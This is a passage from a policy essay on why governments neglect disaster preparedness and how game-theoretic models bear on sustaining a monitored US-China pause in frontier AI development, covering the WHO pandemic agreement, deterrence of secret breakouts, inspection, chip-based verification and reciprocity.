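The paper's results suggest that voters fail to reward preparedness because its benefits are shared, rather than because voters are short-sighted, as the title implies. Voters gave no credit even for preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term. They rewarded relief only when it reached individuals as direct payments. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, brought the president's party no measurable gain in votes. The benefits of testing AI models are also shared, so a government might get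 little credit for testing even just after an incident.

Other researchers are more optimistic about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who concluded that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. If so, politicians neglect preparation partly because they misjudge the public. Healy and Malhotra have the advantage of using real election results, but their data end in 2004. Neither study applies to China, whose leaders do not face competitive elections, so voters' attitudes can explain the behaviour of only one of the two leading AI states.

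Public criticism also shaped American spending. Between the 1988 and 2004 election cycles, relief spending rose from $5 to $68 per person, while spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to $0.53. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that this shift happened partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims. But after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the government was willing to prepare for the kind of disaster that had just happened, and it gave large new grants to fire departments, mostly because of terrorism. If these grants count as preparedness, preparedness spending rose to $3.55 per person.

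The economist Anthony Downs described such swings of attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on what he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people believe they can solve the problem quickly. Their interest fades as they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and eventually a newer issue replaces it. Downs thought that the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive, so the problem still gets more attention than it did before. He based this account on observation and did not test it statistically. The AI institutes founded in 2023 fit it fairly well, although the alarm that preceded them was caused by a popular product rather than a disaster.

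### The pandemic agreement after COVID-19

Public health officials call this pattern "panic and neglect". Governments spend heavily during an outbreak and cut back after it passes, as many did with the health regulations after SARS. Those that keep preparing can still prepare for the wrong thing. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that British planners had not anticipated a disease that, like COVID-19, could be spread by people without symptoms.

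COVID-19 was a far greater shock than SARS, and governments responded with a more ambitious treaty. In May 2025, two years after the WHO declared the emergency over, its member states adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement. They postponed the most contentious part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit sharing", under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and gain access to the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have finished the annex.

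The bargain could be expensive for drug companies and their home countries. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the agreement, sets out the main terms. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their production of relevant products, donating at least 10 percent and reserving the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices. The annex still has to define which manufacturers count as participants.

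Negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026 but asked for more time that month, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reported, and the deadline moved to May 2027. A seventh round of talks in July ended without consensus. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries wanted to let people use the genetic data anonymously. Developing countries would then have no guarantee of receiving the vaccines made with it, because nobody could tell which companies had used their data.

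Ramakrishnan reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) that some delegations at the eighth round of talks in September saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. But one of the Pandemic Agreement's original negotiators warned of the dangers of delay in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), and the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration calling on governments to conclude the talks.

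The ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text, though participants reported significant progress, including on how to share benefits under a legally binding system. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported that negotiators planned three more rounds between January and March 2027.

Governments kept sending negotiators, who disagreed about a real question of fairness, so "neglect" is not quite the right word. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reported that Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group at the opening of the ninth round, insisted that access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits have equal standing. Pakistan argued that countries would share quickly and confidently once they could see what they would get in return. Such disputes can delay a treaty even when everyone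 is afraid of a pandemic.

The dispute was probably easier to prolong because there was no pandemic. In an outbreak, drug companies urgently need samples and poorer countries need vaccines just as urgently, so both sides lose by waiting. Between outbreaks, each can hold out for better terms. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates that their real deadline was the next pandemic, "which could arrive at any time". But nobody knew when that would be, and the delegates had already missed one deadline without visible harm.

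The contrast with SARS suggests that a bigger shock does not necessarily produce a faster agreement. Governments agreed on the revised health regulations, which mainly required domestic spending, two years after SARS. Six years after COVID-19 began, they had still not completed an agreement under which companies would hand over part of their production. In Milinski's experiment, too, contributing more made sense only when the risk was higher. However, distrust between rich and poor countries also slowed the pandemic talks, so we cannot tell how much of the delay came from the larger demand.

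Even after the annex is finished, governments would still have to decide whether to join the treaty. Canada's government has said it will decide whether to sign only after countries adopt the annex, and its parliament would then have at least 21 sitting days to consider the treaty before ratification. The United States, home to several of the largest drug companies, says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. Rebel News reported that the country has also rejected the latest amendments to the health regulations.

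Funding was uncertain too. A Sense of Place Magazine's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2026), an article sympathetic to the WHO's critics, puts the proposed cost of preparedness at around $31 billion a year. It also reports that major donors had reduced their support for the WHO, leaving it more dependent on a few large voluntary contributors, and that donors had earmarked most of its budget for particular purposes.

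The magazine's case for spending less is that outbreaks between 2000 and 2019 killed far fewer people than the models behind the $31 billion figure would suggest, while malaria, tuberculosis and HIV kill many people every year. Ramesh Thakur, a former UN official, argues that planning for frequent, severe pandemics would misallocate scarce money. Governments do have to weigh a possible pandemic against diseases that are killing people now, but the 2000–2019 period ended just before COVID-19. When most deaths come from rare, very large outbreaks, an average taken over the years between them makes the danger look smaller than it is.

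## The temptation to break an AI pause and the monitoring that deters it

A state that secretly resumed AI development during a pause might gain a decisive advantage over its rival, so the rival would want a way to detect it. Gan built his model to work out how much monitoring a pause needs and whether states would pay for it. He wanted to test proposals such as Plan A, in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project imagines the United States and China pausing the most advanced AI development from 2035 to 2040.

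His two states first decide whether to have an agreement. The leading state proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and then each decides in secret whether to comply.

The payoffs are the C, T, R and S of the prisoner's dilemma. In general form, Y is the value a state puts on survival, Z is the value of strategic control, and χ is the share of control it keeps unless one side breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is p0 if neither state advances, p1 if one does and p2 if both do. Developing costs c and pausing costs d.

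- C = (1 − p0)(Y + χZ) − d
- T = (1 − p1)(Y + Z) − c
- R = (1 − p2)(Y + χZ) − c
- S = (1 − p1)Y − d

Gan's baseline values give C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Each state is therefore 1.5 better off in a shared pause than in a race. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of this and the saved development cost for 0.6.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Suppose one state complies and the other secretly advances. If the compliant state finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets R (1.0). If it doesn't, the cheat gets T (3.2). The cheat would have got 2.5 by complying, so it either gains 0.7 or loses 1.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

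"In time" means within the response window, the time a state has to discover a breakout and answer it before the lead becomes decisive. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that it would produce if a breakout were under way. Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives during a window of w months is e^(−mw). Compliance is the better choice if

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R.

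Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

In the baseline ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The follower's window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032 per month. At that rate the average wait for a finding would be 31 months. If the window were half as long, m would have to be twice as high.

Deterrence thus takes fairly little monitoring, but a state that cheated anyway at this level would still succeed 68 percent of the time. In the model, governments calculate their expected payoffs correctly and act on them. A government that fears for its survival may want better odds of stopping a rival that miscalculates. Reducing the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

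The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the baseline, a compliant state that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 if it races and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it would restart.

### What states would pay for it

Each unit of m costs a state η, which Gan sets at 27. A state accepts the agreement only if the pause, after it has paid for monitoring, is still worth at least as much as a race. This puts an upper limit on monitoring:

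m ≤ (C − R)/η.

In the baseline the limit is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. The pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is no more than this, which means the window must satisfy

w ≥ ηξ/(C − R) = 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.89 months.

Gan calls 6.89 months the critical window. With less time, the states could still deter a breakout, but they would have to spend more on monitoring than the agreement is worth to them.

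Even a long window doesn't guarantee a pause. If each state expects the other to cheat, each does better by cheating, so racing remains an equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither state can improve on by changing only its own). The model can show when a pause is possible, but not whether states will choose one. Cooperation may be easier for real governments because they deal with each other repeatedly.

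The figure of 27 is a demanding assumption. Monitoring would cost each state 0.86 at the start of the pause, more than half of what it gains from the agreement.

### Why the window shrinks

The follower in Gan's example is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas. As it gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader and must rely on its own research, which is much slower. The six-month gap is close to the one between Chinese and American models, which has averaged seven months since 2023, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

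The follower's own research depends on its computing power. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, and that a state needs four times as much computing power to do research twice as fast. The speed at which the follower could do research therefore doubles every year. A follower that waits longer before cheating starts from the same capability but advances faster.

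| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings per month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, a shared pause with enough monitoring has a value of only 0.70, compared with 1.0 for a race, so both states would rather race. Their preference switches to racing at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months.

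Negotiators could easily overlook the shrinking window when they set an inspection standard. A guarantee to discover any breakout within ten months would be good enough at the start of the pause but too slow after a year, when the follower could overtake in 8.6 months. Gan suggests that a longer agreement could tighten its detection standard over time or schedule an earlier restart.

### What moves the end date

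The date of 18.9 months depends on Gan's chosen inputs, so how it moves when they change is more informative than the date itself.

| Change from the baseline | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.8 | Never holds |
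| The leader needs two months to restart | 12.0 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 12.0 | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| The follower gets only 41% of its initial progress from the leader | 7.6 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | 4.4 | 6.9 | Never holds |

The price of monitoring has one of the largest effects on how long the pause can hold. At half the baseline cost, it can hold until month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, a breakout would not succeed before the scheduled restart, so an unanswered breakout is no longer a danger. The growth rate of computing power matters about as much. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the pause could hold only until month 10.9. An agreement that also limited the installation of new chips should therefore last longer, although Gan does not model one.

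Agreements between near equals are harder to sustain. A follower that had the leader's computing power but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from breaking a pause would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. The states would refuse to pay for that much monitoring at the baseline price, but at half that price they could at least begin a pause.

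When two countries have equally capable models, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. Whether monitoring can help then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes the equivalent of a full year's progress, the pause can hold for 12.4 months. If six months' progress is enough, no pause is possible at the baseline price.

The last date also depends on expectations about who would win a race. If the leader expects 55 percent of control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the pause, and the last date falls to month 10.8. If the leader expects 45 percent, the date moves to month 25.7.

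Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. In Gan's simulation of the two programmes, a follower that did as much safety research as the leader would reduce the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Applying this cut to the 10 percent risk in the game raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout becomes less tempting and the states become willing to pay more for monitoring. These two effects together add more than six months. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety research, but the arrangement would still be worthwhile if this raised monitoring costs by up to 27 percent.

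None of these changes alone would obviously sustain a five-year pause like the one in Plan A. Such a pause would need cheaper monitoring, a slower build-up of chips, or several of these changes together.

### If governments come to think the danger is smaller

Gan holds the payoffs fixed throughout the pause, but in a quiet period governments may lower their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The following calculation, which is not in his paper, puts lower risks into his formulas and leaves everything else unchanged.

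Suppose both governments halve all three probabilities of catastrophe, to 5 percent if neither state advances, 10 percent if one does and 20 percent if both do. Then:

- C = 0.95 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.65
- T = 0.9 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.7
- R = 0.8 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.6

Everything looks better to these governments, but a race improves by 0.6 and an unanswered breakout by 0.5, while the shared pause improves by only 0.15. The gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.05. Breaking the agreement becomes more tempting, with ξ rising from 0.383 to ln(2.1/1.05), or 0.693. States therefore need more monitoring just as they become less willing to pay for it, and the critical window rises to

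27 × 0.693/1.05 = 17.8 months.

The follower's window is only 12 months even on the first day, so the pause fails at the start. It would fail even with a smaller change of mind. If the governments lowered all three probabilities by 30 percent, the critical window would be 12.2 months, slightly longer than the follower's.

Cheaper monitoring can make up for a drop in governments' concern. If governments halve their risk estimates, monitoring costs would have to fall by about a third for the pause to begin at all. If costs also halve, the critical window is about 8.9 months and the pause can hold until about month 11. Governments could invest in cheaper monitoring before a quiet period begins, while they are still worried enough to pay for it.

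Gan's own test with milder risks gives a similar result. He replaces the game's probabilities with ones from a version of his simulation in which unrestrained development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The pause can then hold for only 0.1 months at the baseline monitoring cost, and for 5.3 months at half that cost.

### If they come to think it is greater

Greater fear of catastrophe usually helps sustain the pause. Governments no longer gain from breaking it once they put a lone racer's risk of catastrophe above 34 percent, and monitoring becomes much easier even before that point. At 30 percent, T is 2.7 and the critical window is only about 2.3 months, so the pause could hold even with a much faster follower.

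But fear of a two-sided race can undermine each state's threat to restart development if the other cheats. Suppose governments still think a lone racer has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe but put the risk at more than 53 percent when both race. A state that discovers a breakout would then do better to wait than to restart. The cheating state can expect this and advance without fear of a response. Better monitoring does not help, because the other state already knows about the breakout.

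Gan finds this problem when he uses the higher risks from his simulation, in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would not respond to a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. The pause can hold only from that point until month 10.4. Fear of any advanced development discourages cheating, but fear of a race in particular can therefore weaken an agreement by making the leader less willing to respond to cheating.

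### Whether self-interest could be enough

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that states could stop developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant field) without anyone forcing them to. Their model has two states that choose once between racing and pausing. A state gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose L, which can be larger than the prize for winning. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

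The paper derives how large L must be before a state prefers to pause. If the rival is also pausing, the condition is

L ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and if the rival is racing, it is

L ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

q is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing improves its odds. B is smaller when states are less certain about what it would take to build superintelligence.

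These formulas imply that two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest will both race if L is below about 0.76, given the moderate uncertainty that the paper uses in one of its examples (B = 0.75). Between 0.76 and 2.2, each will pause only if it expects the other to do so. Above 2.2, a state does best to pause even if its rival is racing. If the states are more certain what it takes to win (B = 1.5), the two limits rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. The state that is behind must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause, because it has more to gain from taking risks.

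The formulas support the paper's main claim, because a state might well lose more than twice as much in a catastrophe that killed everyone as it could gain by winning. But they don't show that governments see it that way. Roussel and colleagues say perceived danger is rising and cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls and the creation of the safety institutes. Much of this evidence predates the Paris summit, after which governments stopped mentioning catastrophic risk in their joint declarations. The paper also cites a 2025 poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, but governments have not followed that view so far. The paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a prohibition.

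Cheating could also stop being worthwhile if getting ahead didn't let a state dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first country to build AI as capable as the best human experts could do so. If it couldn't, T would be lower. In Gan's baseline, control is worth 4. If it were worth only 2, T and C would both be 1.6, and a state would gain nothing from a breakout. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think a state can influence that choice and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

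Arguments of this kind could matter in a quiet period, because a government that doubts the value of a lead has less reason to cheat even when it thinks the danger is low. The commercial rivalry of 2024 and 2025 suggests that most governments had no such doubts.

### When inspection is itself a threat

The monitoring cost in Gan's model includes only resources. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspectors usually cost very little compared with an arms race or a war, and that states refuse inspection mainly because inspectors learn things that would help an enemy. An agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states will not reach an agreement, however much it would save them both.

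Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the presidential palaces that were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security there would have been no war in 2003. That conclusion may be too strong, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have accepted proof that he had disarmed.

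Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and spies could easily see in the shipyards. They failed to limit air and land forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because it didn't want France to discover how poorly prepared Britain was.

AI development looks more like the second case. Data centres are large, but a photograph of one cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. An inspector who could check the work might also see trade secrets, military projects or a model worth stealing. But private companies run many of the relevant sites, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less dangerous where civilian firms own the facilities and a free press already reports on them. By that reasoning, the United States would have less to lose than China from opening its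 data centres, so the two might disagree about how much inspection is reasonable.

Better-designed inspections can reduce the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same terms. The two sides later agreed to narrower inspections for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. At one production site, a sensor would check whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. A trusted third party could similarly protect a state's secrets by reporting only whether the state was complying.

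AI inspectors would need comparable tools. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 candidate methods, including ways to find covert projects, monitor declared organisations and check how they use declared chips. It weighs the methods' effectiveness against privacy concerns and technical difficulty, but only informally. Until governments test such tools, they cannot know whether monitoring would cost more or less than Gan assumes. It would probably need a smaller budget than his figure suggests, but the harm to security could rule out an agreement that both sides could easily afford.

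### How fast the other side can answer

Some of this checking could happen inside the chips. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on the idea, describes AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has been doing. States could use the proofs to verify compliance and handle enforcement themselves. Or the processors could enforce the rules directly, for example by blocking the training of any model above a certain size that had not passed safety checks.

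Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one with direct enforcement, even though no government could simply decide to ignore direct enforcement, because verification alone leaves a defector a smaller lead. If one state breaks a verification-only agreement and the proofs expose it, the others can immediately use their own chips without restriction. Under direct enforcement, a state that had secretly found a way around the controls could race while its rivals were still working out how to unlock their chips. In Gan's terms, those rivals would have a longer restart delay, and a delay of only two months shortens the baseline pause from 18.9 months to 10.9.

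Their argument rests on a simple condition. Give a shared agreement the value 1, winning the race the value V, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe the value 0. If P is the chance of catastrophe in a race and F is the chance that the first defector goes on to win if there is no catastrophe, then both states keep the agreement when

V × (1 − P) × F < 1.

With V at 1.5 and P at 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as F is below 74 percent. Rapid detection keeps F close to 50 percent, because neither side has time to build much of a lead. By the same condition, once P is above 33 percent, no head start would make defection worthwhile. (The paper prints a formula that would put this limit at 67 percent, but it does not follow from the condition.)

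This agreement is much less sensitive to perceived danger than Gan's. If P falls from 10 percent to 5, the limit on F only drops from 74 percent to 70, and even governments that saw no danger would keep the agreement if F were below 67 percent. A defector would still be risking a secure position for an uncertain win, and its rival's quick response keeps the odds poor. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of monitoring, and it treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which makes racing look worse than many governments would consider it. The limit on F also depends heavily on V. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement and governments see no danger, F would have to be below 50 percent, which even instant detection might not achieve.

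Even a verified agreement can end very suddenly, because each state keeps large numbers of chips that it could turn to forbidden work as soon as it stopped complying. The ability to respond quickly deters a breakout, but it would also make a race start more abruptly if deterrence failed or if one government wrongly concluded that the other had cheated. Gan leaves false alarms out of his model by assuming that every finding is true. In practice, states would have to decide how much evidence justifies a restart, and each month they spent examining it would leave them less time to respond.

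## Reciprocity between rivals over repeated dealings

Gan's two states choose only once, but real governments deal with each other for decades, so a state that commits a breach today can lose the other side's cooperation for years. Each state can therefore practice reciprocity, making its own compliance depend on the other's. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used computer tournaments and mathematics to argue that reciprocity can keep self-interested players cooperating without any authority above them, if they care enough about future dealings. Axelrod (1992) recalled in *Citation Classic Commentary* that his interest in the subject began with the risk of nuclear war. He and Robert Keohane applied the idea to relations between states in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985).

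### How much the future must count

Suppose that two states play the prisoner's dilemma in every period and that any breach ends their cooperation for good. The discount factor, δ, is how much a state values the next period relative to this one. A state that always complies gets C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A state that breaches gets T once and R in every later period, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

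δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

If Gan's payoffs applied to each period, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 0.32, to sustain cooperation. This equals the chance of timely discovery needed to deter cheating in his one-off game, because both numbers measure how much weight a player considering cheating gives to the other side's response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. Those payoffs would require a discount factor of at least 0.5, though they warn that only the ranking of their numbers matters.

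The discount factor depends on both a government's patience and how likely it thinks its partner is to keep to the arrangement. If a government values next year at 90 percent of this year, and sees an 80 percent chance that its partner will still be honouring the same arrangement, its discount factor is 0.72. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) lists unstable governments, elections and domestic pressure to renege among the things that lower the discount factor. After the American reversals of 2025, other countries had reason to use a lower figure when dealing with Washington.

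The division of benefits also affects whether an agreement holds. In Fearon's model, an even deal between two equally powerful states is easier to enforce than a lopsided one, because the state with the smaller share of a lopsided deal has more to gain by breaking it. For example, suppose the states share a benefit of 1 per period, a state that cheats alone gets 2, and each loses 1 if both cheat. An equal split requires both states to have a discount factor of at least 0.5. If one state gets only 0.2 of the benefit, its discount factor must be at least 0.6.

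### Calm and crisis

The condition so far assumes that cooperation is worth the same in every period. But in a quiet period, most of the value of cooperating may come from its benefits in a future crisis. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, worked out how cooperation can last when the stakes keep changing. They studied companies that tacitly keep prices high while demand rises and falls, but their method also works for states.

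Suppose compliance is worth 0.5 per period in calm and 10 in a crisis, compared with having no agreement, and a breach in calm brings an immediate gain of 3. With a discount factor of 0.8, a benefit that recurs in every future period is worth four times its per-period value, since 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 4. If states expect a crisis in 10 percent of periods, the average benefit is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 per period, so future cooperation is worth 5.8. A state would therefore not breach, because it would give up 5.8 to gain 3.

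| Expected share of periods in crisis | Average benefit per period | Value of future cooperation | Does it outweigh a gain of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.45 | 5.80 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.975 | 3.90 | Yes |
| 2% | 0.69 | 2.76 | No |

The agreement fails once the expected share drops below about 2.6 percent, which happens during a calm period, before anyone knows whether the lower estimate was right. It also fails if only one of the two governments becomes less worried, because that government will cheat while the other still values the deal.

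At 2 percent, the agreement would hold with a small change, either a discount factor of 0.82 or an increase in the benefit in calm from 0.5 to 0.57. Everyday benefits such as shared test results could therefore matter more than their size suggests, because states receive them in nearly every period.

The example assumes that crises occur at random with a constant probability, that both states recognise one when it begins, and that cheating in a crisis is not too tempting to deter. It also assumes that each breach is discovered after one period and doesn't give the cheat a decisive lead. Most importantly, it assumes that a breach ends cooperation even in later crises. That threat may not be believable, since both states would badly want to cooperate again once a crisis began. If they would do so regardless of past breaches, a cheat would lose only the benefits of cooperation in calm periods.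 Even with crises in 10 percent of periods, those benefits are worth only 4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.8, and the agreement would fail.

Rotemberg and Saloner found that companies are often most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high, and that a cartel can survive by accepting lower profits at such times. In the example here, states are most tempted to cheat in calm periods, so the equivalent is to ask less of them then. If lighter duties halved both the benefit in calm and the gain from a breach in the 2 percent case, future cooperation would be worth 4 × (0.98 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 10) = 1.78, more than the 1.5 a state would gain by cheating. This works only if the lighter duties leave states ready to cooperate when a crisis comes. If neglected preparations reduced the value of cooperation in a crisis from 10 to below 6.5, the lighter agreement would fail too.

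Two studies of industry, neither involving governments, give mixed evidence. Rotemberg and Saloner thought that the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and cement prices fitted their theory. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions, although prices in the most profitable industries tended to move against the business cycle, as the theory predicts.

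### False alarms and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat is the best-known reciprocal strategy. A player complies at first and then copies the other side's last move. Two strict tit-for-tat players can cooperate indefinitely only if they never misread each other.

Suppose both states are complying when state A wrongly concludes that state B has cheated. A retaliates in the next period. B sees a real breach and retaliates in the period after that. By then A has seen B comply and has gone back to complying, so the two now take turns punishing each other. If the state whose turn it is to comply retaliates instead because of another false alarm, both end up racing and neither will stop first. If each state had false alarms in 5 percent of the periods in which the other complied, the two would cooperate fully for about 10 periods on average, and would be locked in a race after about 30.

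They can avoid this by sometimes letting an apparent breach pass. If each overlooks half of the apparent breaches, then with the same rate of false alarms each will comply about 95 percent of the time in the long run. But they will also overlook half of the deliberate breaches. With Gan's payoffs, a state gains 0.7 from a single breach and loses 1.9 if the other retaliates in the next period. At a discount factor of 0.8, retaliation must be at least 46 percent likely to deter the breach, so the states could not overlook much more than half of apparent breaches and still deter deliberate ones.

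Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed another remedy, limited punishment, in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Companies in their model can see the market price but not each other's output, so they can't tell whether a low price is due to cheating or a fall in demand. When the price drops below an agreed level, the companies compete for a fixed time and then resume cooperation. Nobody cheats, but price wars still break out when demand falls, because if companies ignored low prices, each would have a reason to cheat.

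In the calm-and-crisis example, limited punishment has to last longer, and takes up more of the states' time, as they become less worried about a crisis. Suppose false alarms trigger punishment in 5 percent of the periods in which both states comply, and every real breach triggers it too. If states expect a crisis in 10 percent of periods, five periods of racing are enough to deter a breach, and the states spend about 20 percent of their time punishing each other over false alarms. If they expect one in 5 percent of periods, deterrence takes 16 periods of racing, and that share rises to about 44 percent. Below 4.7 percent, no punishment is long enough. The limit was 2.6 percent without false alarms. It is higher with them because they keep interrupting cooperation, so a state that cheats has less to lose.

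States can also reduce false alarms, for example by using the incident channel between Washington and Beijing to explain a late report before anyone retaliates.

### Hard bargaining over a long future

Axelrod's argument assumes that both sides have already accepted an agreement. Fearon objects that states must first bargain over its terms, and that a long future makes this bargaining harder. When states expect to live with an agreement for decades, a slightly better deal is worth a lot, and they lose relatively little by waiting another year for it.

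His model has two possible deals, and each state prefers a different one. Both go without the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. Call the gap between a state's payoffs from the two deals g, the yearly cost of having no agreement c for each state, and the yearly discount rate r, which is low when states care a lot about the future. When there is a delay, its expected length is

g/(r × (1 + 2c − g)).

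In Fearon's example, g is 1, c is 5 and the discount rate r is 10 percent, so the expected delay is one year. Halving the discount rate doubles the delay to two years.

The same formula implies that a quiet period prolongs negotiations. If governments come to believe that they lose 1 unit a year without an agreement instead of 5, the expected delay rises from one year to five. The slow talks on the annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement are consistent with this.

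Trade negotiations provide some evidence for hard bargaining. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon interprets the early nuclear arms race similarly. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely. He saw this as bargaining power the United States should not give up for little in return.

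Negotiators have some ways around the problem. The model allows only two deals, but states can usually propose something in between. When each side knows what the other would accept, models that allow compromise offers typically predict immediate agreement. When they don't know, delay can return, because a state shows that it needs better terms by holding out. States should also agree faster on an arrangement they expect to last only a short time, but a shorter future weakens the threat that keeps them compliant. And if both sides know exactly when cooperation will end, each has a reason to cheat in the last period, and therefore in the one before it. Fearon thinks this problem matters little in practice, partly because it disappears when the states are unsure of the date.

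Fearon's cases don't isolate the effect of a long future. He acknowledges that it is hard to measure how much governments discount the future, and that technical complexity and domestic politics also delay agreements. The objection applies only to reaching an agreement, not to reciprocity once states have one.

He also infers that states have little reason to fight over terms that nobody could enforce, so they may readily sign vague agreements for other political purposes. Quick consensus on an AI declaration may therefore be a sign that governments don't expect it to bind them.

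### When a lead leaves no later round

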